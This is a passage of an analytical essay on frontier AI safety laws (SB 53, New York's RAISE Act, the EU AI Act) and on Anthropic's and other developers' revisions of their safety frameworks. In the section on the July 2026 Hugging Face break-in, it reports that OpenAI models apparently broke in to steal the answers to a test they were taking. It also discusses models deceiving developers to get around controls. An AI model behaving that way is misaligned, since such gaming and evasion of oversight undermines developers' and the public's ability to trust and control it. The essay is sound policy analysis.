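In the earlier calculation, the law raises *c*, the loss from a breach that someone discovers. It may also raise *p*, the chance of discovery, by protecting employees who report a breach. It hardly changes *r*, the trouble of rewriting a policy, because it only adds the need to publish an explanation. A company could raise *r* itself. Its framework has to describe how the company revisits and updates it, so the company could require a board vote and 60 days' notice before any weakening. The law doesn't require such a strict procedure, but it would enforce one that a company adopted, so skipping the notice would be a violation.

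The duty also gives companies a reason to promise less. The attorney general can enforce a promise of outside testing much more easily than a promise to take appropriate measures, and company lawyers will presumably point this out. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the California law and said its Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. If that division holds, Anthropic can make stricter promises in the policy that the state cannot enforce. It might not hold, because SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and the Responsible Scaling Policy seems to fit that definition too.

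### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53 within six weeks of the law taking effect in January 2026. OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The group said that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required special safeguards against deception and sabotage by such a model, and that OpenAI appeared not to have put them in place.

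OpenAI's defense depended on what the framework meant, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The company called the wording "ambiguous" and said the framework required the safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex did not have this ability, but said it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgment.

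Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. OpenAI had explained its reading in the safety report released with the model, so outsiders had no chance to dispute it beforehand. Interpreting a rule is a third way around it, besides breaking or amending it. A company that interprets its own policy can settle a doubtful passage in its own favor when it matters, and because the text stays the same, it doesn't have to publish a justification for changing it.

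OpenAI may well be right about what it meant. When researchers write a framework as an internal guide, it will have gaps that nobody notices until a lawyer reads it. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty seems to have followed. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little, in his words "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

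### A break-in the law did not cover

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face should have been an easier case. OpenAI's models were apparently trying to steal the answers to a test they were taking. KQED reported that Hugging Face stopped the break-in days before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's own testing.

Even so, SB 53 did not cover the incident, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), because of how the law defines the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report within 15 days. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, and a cyberattack counts only if it causes catastrophic harm. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could argue about whether the escape met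 this last definition. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 after Newsom vetoed his broader bill, told Pho that settling for the narrower law had been a mistake.

Officials turned to older laws instead. In an August 3 letter, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen counterparts, from states including Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, told Sam Altman that OpenAI may have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. They told the company to preserve its records, including those on the safety of its tests, and to protect employees who reported wrongdoing. They also asked it to stop running the type of hacking evaluation that had gone wrong until it could show that it had such tests under control. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena three weeks later. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena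 on September 29, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

These officials can subpoena records that SB 53 doesn't routinely give them, but only after something has gone wrong. If the records show that OpenAI broke a promise in its framework about controlling models it uses internally, California could still bring a case under SB 53, because the duty to follow the framework applies even if no one is hurt.

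OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another company's security (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). That would address what went wrong in July. OpenAI was also introducing such monitoring in August, so the amendment would have required little extra work from it and obliged its competitors to do the same.

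### New York and the European Union

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul thought the act's obligations were broad and not specific enough, and she signed it that December only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. She signed the amendments in March 2026.

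The final text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies much of SB 53 almost word for word, including a developer's duty to comply with its own framework and the 30-day deadline for publishing a revision. One potentially important difference is that New York is creating an office inside its Department of Financial Services, paid for by the developers, that can write rules to implement the law and consider further reporting requirements. New York also requires the framework to describe the company's practices "in detail", a phrase missing from the equivalent passage in California's law, and the office might be able to decide how much detail is required.

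The European Union set legal duties first and then asked companies for frameworks. Its AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk to evaluate those models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Companies can show compliance by following a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Those that sign its safety and security chapter agree to write a framework, follow it and send the full text to the Commission's AI Office. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but it must still comply with the Act by other means.

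| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company publishes | The framework, with limited redactions | The framework, with limited redactions | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Who can rewrite the framework | The company, which publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days | The company, on the same terms | The company, which sends the new text to the AI Office within five business days |
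| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Whistleblowers | Extra rights for some safety staff | No clause of its own | The EU's general whistleblower directive |
| Who enforces it | The attorney general | The attorney general, with a new office that can write rules | The Commission, which can demand documents, test models and require a company to withdraw one |
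| Start date | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2025 for the duties, August 2026 for fines |

In Europe, the second developer in the example could still edit its framework, but the AI Act would require it to assess and reduce systemic risk whatever the new version said. If the Commission thought the overnight tests were inadequate, it could say so and eventually impose a fine. The European approach therefore sets a minimum standard for the content of the policy. But the Commission needs enough expertise to disagree with the company about what adequate testing is, while an American attorney general only has to compare what the company did with what it said.

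American states seem to be settling on the lighter approach. Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of an emerging consensus on published frameworks.

New York may still require the outside checks that California left out. The New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), which went to a committee in July, would make each large developer hire an outside verifier every year to report on whether the developer had followed its framework. The verifier would get unredacted documents and would have to say where the framework was too unclear to assess. Such a finding would have been useful in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Developers would still choose and pay the verifier, as the plants in Gujarat did, but they could not make payment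 depend on the result, and from 2029 they could choose only state-accredited firms.

### Attempts to override the states

Congress could override SB 53 without California's consent, because the law does not apply where federal law preempts it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Supporters tried again that autumn with a provision for the annual defense bill, and 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose it, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*. The final bill did not include the provision.

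President Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws that his administration considered burdensome. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, as the law firm Alston & Bird noted. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but it can direct federal lawyers to sue over one. The threat of a lawsuit may influence what other states pass.

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic, an AI developer, had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the bill would have overridden some state laws, and safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would not have required outside evaluators to have a license. To block a model, the government would have had to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic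 risk. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough."

The draft went further than SB 53 on one point, since SB 53 gives California no power to block a release. A federal law could therefore override state laws and still be stricter than they were. The danger is a federal law that removes the state duties and puts little in their place. A company that can no longer easily rewrite its own policy may find it worth spending money to get the statute rewritten instead, and one federal law would be easier to change than several state ones.

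### Laws that employers could mostly ignore

Even a law can be ceremonial. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. For the study *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers a few months after the law took effect and found that 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted the required notice to job applicants.

Outsiders could not tell whether the roughly 95 percent of employers that posted no audit were breaking the law. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer that posts nothing may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may be ignoring the law. Nearly all of the few published audits showed results better than the level at which courts tend to suspect discrimination. Employers with worse results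 may have concluded that the law didn't apply to them.

The city could have asked the employers that posted nothing, but it mostly waited for complaints. The state comptroller's audit of December 2025 found that it had received two in two years. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, three-quarters were misrouted. State auditors also found at least 17 possible violations among 32 companies that city officials had reviewed and found only one problem with.

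The frontier AI laws avoid part of this problem. Revenue and computing power determine who is covered, so a leading developer can't decide for itself that it is exempt. But the developer still decides whether a model has crossed one of its own thresholds, and most of its duties depend on that judgment. California, like New York City, also relies heavily on complaints. It has far fewer companies to watch, though, and groups like the Midas Project read every safety report, whereas no one checked the 391 New York employers until the students did.

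In *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, Frimpong (2026) suggests that as rules multiply, organizations could lose control over their AI systems even while adding committees, policies and compliance staff. Authority may be scattered across departments, some of the new structures may exist only for show, control may pass to outside vendors, and managers may become slower to intervene. Frimpong says the paper proposes this theory but doesn't test it.

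The hypothesis probably fits a bank that buys its AI from a supplier better than it fits the supplier, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't depend on a vendor for their own models. They could still end up with so many reviewers that nobody feels entitled to stop a training run. However, the Dutch care providers managed their risks better after inspections, though they had volunteered for them. Researchers could test the hypothesis by measuring how long companies take to act on a serious warning before and after a law comes into force. OpenAI's slow response to the alert in September 2026 shows that such a delay can be measured.

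## Weakened and withdrawn AI safety commitments

Re-decoupling occurs when an organization that had come to follow its policy stops following it, or weakens the policy until it no longer constrains what the organization does. Laws like SB 53 require a developer to follow its safety framework but let it write a weaker one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all revised their frameworks.

A company's practice can drift from its safety commitments while the text stays the same. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had overlooked an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, including those related to chemical and biological misuse. A company can also reinterpret the text, as the Midas Project accused OpenAI of doing with GPT-5.3-Codex. It can move the threshold that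 triggers a duty, add exceptions, or withdraw the commitment, as Google did with its pledge not to build AI weapons.

Drift and reinterpretation are hard to see from outside because they can happen without any change to the published text. Anyone can find a changed threshold or a new exception by comparing two versions of a policy, though it may take an expert to tell whether the rule got weaker. Anthropic keeps a public log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), so that policy's history is easier to follow than most.

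### What Anthropic promised in 2023

The first RSP, of September 2023, sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with higher levels for more capable models. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left most of the content of the higher levels for later. It committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research group GovAI.

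Anthropic said from the start that it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. An ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards would not have qualified.

As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened by calling the RSP "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. That sentence has no condition about competitors, so a reader who stopped there would have thought the promise held whatever competitors did.

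### Early revisions, and the safeguards of May 2025

Version 2.0, in October 2024, replaced many exact requirements with general ones. Anthropic no longer had to use tests it had specified in advance, but had to argue that a model was far enough from a threshold. The new version doubled the time allowed between full rounds of testing, from three months to six. It also dropped a requirement to keep a sixfold margin, measured in effective computing power, between current models and the danger threshold.

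Anthropic (2026) admitted to breaking some of the old rules on the page where it logs these changes. One round of tests finished three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do, and the tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models much riskier, and it deserves some credit for reporting the lapses itself. But it dealt with the late tests partly by allowing more time, and with the missing margin by removing the requirement. It concluded that its policies needed more flexibility and that it should track compliance better.

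The same revision widened the exception for competitors, which no longer required the other developer to be reckless. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. The company would then have to make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

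Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy, in March 2025, made it stricter by adding a threshold for models that could substantially help state weapons programs. But it also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models that needed the level below. Version 2.2, on May 14, narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards.

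Anthropic justified the narrower standard by arguing that the biological danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a technique for bypassing the safeguards than from theft. That may be right, but the timing suggests that Anthropic either could not yet meet the wider standard or did not think doing so was worthwhile.

The release of Opus 4 is nonetheless the best evidence that the RSP constrained Anthropic. The company applied the ASL-3 safeguards when it could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them, although it had not established that it was. In the post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to develop increasingly accurate classifiers to block dangerous biological and chemical content. A written deadline tied to the next model plausibly gives a busy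 company a reason to finish such work.

It's less clear how much the rule constrained Anthropic. The company described the expense of ASL-3 as reasonable, and some other companies built similar classifiers, so Anthropic might have built its own without the RSP. The policy also never made Anthropic pause, because the safeguards were ready, or nearly ready, when the model was.

### What version 3.0 changed

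Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on February 24 and dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. For each danger threshold, Anthropic now lists what it plans to do itself and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

The difference is largest for models that could dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that neither outsiders, insiders nor the model itself will cause a catastrophe. That would probably require security able to stop even state-backed hackers from stealing the model. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, keep and analyze records of all critical development work, study its models' behavior systematically, and report on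 its progress.

Some duties remained unconditional. Anthropic must maintain at least its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. It must explain in periodic risk reports, which are new in this version, why it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks, including the risks of some models that only its staff use. It must also keep a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals on which it publicly grades itself but which it does not treat as hard commitments. An outside organization must review a risk report only if the report covers a model above the AI research threshold and Anthropic has removed so much of the text that readers can't judge the conclusions. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's procedures.

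Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it is developing a model above the AI research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. In that case, it will delay until its own protections are as good as theirs. It also commits to a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard at similar cost, but not necessarily to delay until it has done so.

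These conditions don't cover what may be the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic has to wait only when it is well ahead or when its rivals are also being careful, which is when waiting would set it back least. The company would reply that waiting does the least good in a close race, because others would carry on. Either way, the promise no longer applies when commercial pressure is greatest.

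A simple check for a weakened rule, described earlier, is whether the new text would have forbidden anything the organization was already doing or planning. Version 3.0 has a mixed result on this check. Its reports required considerable new work and disclosure, but its remaining limits on releasing models mostly prohibited Anthropic from removing protections it already had.

The timing also looks suspicious. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals to an acceptable level. On February 10, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that point, but said that ruling it out was getting harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and kept only a higher one. But Anthropic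 had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 without waiting for a model to reach the threshold, so it had not simply avoided the work.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic argued that its thresholds were much vaguer than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that they were safe, but passing did not prove that they were dangerous. A long laboratory trial that it supported gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but hardly any were persuaded when it was unclear whether a model had crossed one.

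It also argued that governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness. It said that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It added that some of the safeguards might be impossible for one company to provide. The research organization RAND described the strongest security standard it had defined as "currently not possible".

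Williams and Freund also argue that the old policy gave Anthropic a motive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so could trigger enormous expense or a pause.

These reasons don't all support the same change. Vague thresholds are a good reason to rewrite the thresholds, but not to drop the pause, because Anthropic had already shown with Opus 4 that it could act cautiously when a test was inconclusive. The decision to drop the pause therefore depends on the argument about competition. That argument assumes that Anthropic is safer than whoever would overtake it, and that its own progress does not push the others to go faster. Anthropic's chief executive accepts in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Nobody outside the company can easily check whether the safety benefit of Anthropic's lead outweighs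 this acceleration, and Anthropic has a strong financial interest in the answer.

### A broken promise or an honest correction

Some people who follow AI safety closely said Anthropic employees had told them the RSP was binding. One critic recalled more than a dozen such conversations, many about whether Anthropic had already broken a vaguer promise not to push AI capabilities forward. The employees had answered that the RSP was the explicit commitment and that people should hold the company to it. Other critics said people had made career decisions because of the promise to pause.

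Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, acknowledged that people could easily have gotten the impression that the policy committed Anthropic to a unilateral pause, and that the company was responsible for that impression. But he said he had always expected a new kind of policy to change drastically. In his earlier writing, he had presented such commitments mainly as a step toward regulation and had discussed escape clauses. He also said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom.

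The critics' strongest argument is that a company free to change its promise at any time has not really committed to pausing when a danger appears, because it will pause only if its leaders still want to. On this view, version 3.0 showed that the promise had always been weak.

That goes slightly too far. Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, and readers could reasonably expect the company to correct bad tests and impractical rules. They had less reason to expect it to drop the central promise on the grounds that competitors had not made the same one. Competition was an obvious problem in 2023, which is presumably why the first version had an emergency exception. If the company had meant its promise to depend on competitors, it could have said so prominently.

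The revision was therefore probably both a breach and an honest correction. Anthropic appears to have followed its own procedure for changing the text, and it explained its reasons openly before the situation it feared had arisen. Both were better than quietly ignoring the rule. But announcing the change early doesn't stop it from being a breach, or undo what people did because they believed the earlier promise.

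GovAI researchers Williams and Freund came to a fairly favorable view after an initially negative reaction. They thought that dropping the commitment to pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible alarm, and they doubted that a report admitting to high risk would get as much attention. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse. But they valued the new information about internal models and the reasoning behind releases, and noted that Anthropic had not lowered its existing protections. Losing the commitment troubled them less than it did some others because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

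Williams and Freund thought Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and invoke the exception when the time came, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last option. Anthropic could arguably also have kept the promise and let someone outside management decide when competitors' conduct excused the company from it. The trustees already had a similar role, since they could veto risk reports that rely heavily on competitors' conduct. Williams and Freund also suggested that Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or a board vote before it released models above a certain capability.

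### What happened after the rewrite

The four later versions, up to July 2026, strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In April, version 3.1 clarified what counted as doubling the pace of AI progress, and version 3.2 gave the trustees more say over outside reviews. Version 3.3, in May, rewrote the higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons. It had applied to models that could significantly help a competent team cause far more damage than COVID-19. It now applies to models that could stand in for one of a few hundred leading specialists, but the damage need only be comparable to COVID-19. The new skill requirement probably makes the threshold harder to reach, while the lower damage requirement makes it easier.

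Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, changed the AI research threshold again. The threshold is not met if AI tools double the speed of progress compared with what it would be without them, but other problems slow it so much that the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic chose this rule because it wanted the threshold to mark the point where AI progress starts to feed on itself. The new version also let Anthropic limit access to the full risk reports to as few as 200 employees, whereas all staff with ordinary clearance could previously see them. It also required Anthropic to disclose every redaction in a public report. Version 3.4 was apparently still in force in November.

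The new reports have been more than a formality. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August edition, Zvi Mowshowitz admits having wrongly doubted them, because Anthropic disclosed a lot that it did not have to, some of it alarming. One example is the gap in the classifiers, so a policy with fewer limits on releases helped expose a lapse in practice. Anthropic also met some of its Roadmap goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company finished an automated system for attacking its own safeguards, nearly three months ahead of the target date.

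Outside reviewers have been able to disagree in public. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's first risk report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. The RSP does not oblige Anthropic to stop when a reviewer reaches such a conclusion. A later review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), assessed the risk that Anthropic's models would pursue harmful goals. The reviewers disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. The company made no redactions, and the reviewers expected different terms in future.

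On November 10, in a filing for its share sale, Anthropic said it now considered the AI research threshold met. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen from current ones. Its August report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unredacted figures, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

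The announcement fits the argument that the old policy discouraged honesty. Declaring the threshold now had much lighter consequences, and Anthropic declared it based on a forecast when it could have waited for firmer evidence. A company selling shares also has legal reasons to disclose such things. But the declaration also shows what the rewrite gave up. Under the 2025 versions, a model with roughly this ability would have needed protection against theft by state-backed hackers before Anthropic could go ahead. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must carry out research, monitoring and assessments, and write reports. The old requirement applied to actual models, so it might not have taken effect yet.

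Outsiders also can't check the forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, which is better than nothing, but readers have to trust its judgment of evidence they can't see.

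Anthropic then slowed down anyway. On November 30 it said it would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). Pre-training is the first and largest stage of building a model. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reported for CNN that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could catch up.

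Anthropic was still willing to hold back after it dropped its promise to pause. But the delay is much weaker than the pause promised in 2023, because the company chose its length and can end it at any time. Amodei still called stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable. He presented the company's measures as voluntary first steps that it hoped to formalize over time. For now, Anthropic resembles the police agencies that practiced community policing without a formal policy and so remained free to stop.

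*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it counts against the idea that investors will punish any delay. They might react differently to a pause with no end date while OpenAI kept releasing models. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company in the near term and sometimes doesn't. This inconsistency is roughly what one would expect from a company whose restraint depends on its executives' judgment.

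### Competitor clauses at other companies

Anthropic's competitors have also made their safeguards depend on what other developers do. Google DeepMind published a new version of its Frontier Safety Framework on February 4, 2025, the same day Google dropped its weapons pledge. DeepMind wrote that some protections would do society much less good if other developers did not use them, and it presented those protections as recommendations for the whole industry. Its decision to adopt the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic made almost the same argument a year later and got far more criticism for it, probably because it had promised more.

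In its April 2025 revision of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the competitor.

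| Developer and date | When competitors' conduct matters | What the company may do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a bad actor about to cause a catastrophe | Loosen its restrictions |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A competitor passes, or will soon pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Lower its safeguards while urging the US government to regulate |
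| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | Decline to adopt some of its own |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its requirements, after announcing this and assessing the overall risk |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic has no clear lead, and some competitor lacks strong safeguards | Go ahead without the recommended safeguards, after reporting on the risks |

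OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's current terms because it starts from strong safeguards and OpenAI must justify any departure. Anthropic starts with weaker obligations and takes on stronger ones only if certain facts about its competitors are clear. When the facts are uncertain, as they usually are between secretive companies, OpenAI's wording favors keeping the safeguards, while Anthropic's favors going ahead. But both companies decide for themselves whether their conditions apply.

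Such clauses can make promises more credible, since a company is more likely to keep a promise that doesn't require it to fall behind its competitors. But they also make each company's safeguards depend on what the others do. Suppose three developers each promise strong safeguards as long as the other two have them. All three can keep their safeguards or all three can drop them without breaking a promise. One company could lead the rest to drop their safeguards, and it might be a company that never made a promise. To prevent this, someone the companies trust would have to check each one's safeguards and tell the others.

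Changes elsewhere were mixed. OpenAI's 2025 revision removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks under its framework. A few months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale.

### Why the promises were cheap to reverse

Anthropic wrote its policy and could revise it alone, because the trustees have no veto over the text. By contrast, no single government could have revised the Helsinki Final Act. Anthropic has to publish a new version only by the day it takes effect, so critics may have no chance to object before the decision is made.

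Nobody outside Anthropic had a right to enforce the promise either. People who took jobs or gave advice because of it had no contract that entitled them to a pause. Some critics said they no longer trusted Anthropic. Nolan reports that by November the company faced mounting criticism from the AI safety community, which it had once counted as its closest ally. Anthropic recruits from this community, so that is a loss, but customers and investors seem to have cared much less.

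A promise is easier to withdraw when neither side knows exactly what keeping it would involve, and the most expensive parts of Anthropic's promise were also the least specific. Anthropic had hardly defined the safeguards for ASL-4 and above, so in 2026 no one could point to a particular protection it had failed to build.

Competitors had made no equivalent promise, which made this one harder to keep and gave Anthropic a respectable reason to drop it. In the earlier calculation, the value of a forbidden release, *g*, grew as the race became closer, while what Anthropic would lose by rewriting the policy, *r*, stayed low. Amodei proposes legislation that would bind every developer, including a limit on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. This would address competition directly, but Anthropic can't enact it.

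The company could make its own policy harder to weaken without help from competitors or Congress. For example, it might require the trustees' consent and two months' public notice before relaxing a safeguard, with an emergency exception that the trustees would have to approve. Such a rule would not delay a model unless the company wanted to lower its standards.

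## A model of lenient standards first and scrutiny later

A promise that a company can easily rewrite may still be useful if it leads the company to adopt a standard that later becomes harder to ignore. *A Bait-and-Switch Model of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Haack, Martignoni and Schoeneborn, 2021) presents a mathematical model of this idea. It concludes that an industry can sometimes end up with more companies following a standard if outsiders can't check compliance at first (the bait) and scrutiny arrives later (the switch).

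A shorter version, *Exploring the Institutionalization of Corporate Responsibility* (Haack and Schoeneborn, 2015), sets out the disagreement behind the model. Many researchers favor transparency, which lets outsiders see what a company does and how well, because it exposes companies that only pretend to follow a policy. Others see benefits in opacity. When outsiders can't easily judge a company's conduct, managers have room to experiment with a policy they don't yet know how to carry out, and some come to follow it. Haack and Schoeneborn argue that both sides can be right at different times.

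In the model, every company in an industry is a non-adopter (N), a ceremonial adopter (C) or a substantive adopter (S). In each period, a company stays in its current state or moves to another, with fixed probabilities that depend only on that state and on whether the industry is opaque or transparent (a Markov chain). Haack and Schoeneborn compared industries that stay transparent, industries that stay opaque, and industries that switch in either direction.

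Opacity followed by transparency produces the most substantive adopters under two conditions. First, non-adopters must rarely go straight to substantive adoption, since otherwise the lenient period wastes time. This seems realistic for large companies, where putting a policy into practice is slow and expensive. Second, substantive adopters must rarely quit once they are under scrutiny. Haack and Schoeneborn think this is realistic too, and cite the "moral entrapment" that Haack and colleagues described among the Equator Principles banks.

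### A worked example

The probabilities in this table are illustrative and are not the authors' own.

| Present state | Next period under opacity | Next period under transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Non-adopter (N) | 60% stay, 40% become C | 98% stay, 2% become S |
| Ceremonial adopter (C) | 10% become N, 80% stay, 10% become S | 50% become N, 20% stay, 30% become S |
| Substantive adopter (S) | 10% become C, 90% stay | 2% become N, 98% stay |

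Suppose none of the 1,000 companies in an industry has adopted the standard. Under opacity, 400 adopt it ceremonially in the first period and nobody adopts it substantively. In the second period, 40 of those 400 begin to follow the standard, 40 drop it and 320 remain ceremonial adopters, while 240 of the other 600 companies adopt it ceremonially. The industry then has 400 non-adopters, 560 ceremonial adopters and 40 substantive adopters. After five periods, it has about 205 non-adopters, 604 ceremonial adopters and 191 substantive adopters.

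With transparency from the start, no company adopts the standard just for show, because outsiders would notice. But only 20 companies adopt it substantively in the first period, and only 92 follow it after five periods.

Suppose the opaque industry comes under scrutiny after the fifth period. Of its 604 ceremonial adopters, about 302 quit in the next period, 181 begin to follow the standard and 121 keep pretending. Nearly all of the 191 substantive adopters stay, so the number of companies following the standard almost doubles, to 373. By the tenth period it is about 430, or 43 percent. The share would have been 34 percent under lasting opacity, 17 percent under lasting transparency, and 23 percent under five periods of transparency followed by five of opacity.

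The result depends a good deal on the first condition. If 10 percent of non-adopters, rather than 2 percent, jumped straight to substantive adoption in each transparent period, transparency from the start would do slightly better than the switch (60 percent against 59).

The advantage over early transparency also fades. With the original probabilities, the same share of companies moves each way between N and S under transparency, so any path that ends in lasting transparency tends toward 50 percent. After ten periods, the switch is 26 percentage points ahead of starting with transparency, but after fifty it is only about 5 points ahead. Lasting opacity tends toward 44 percent. So in this example, the lenient start mostly speeds up adoption and has little effect on its final level. Faster adoption could still be worth a lot if the standard prevents harm in the meantime.

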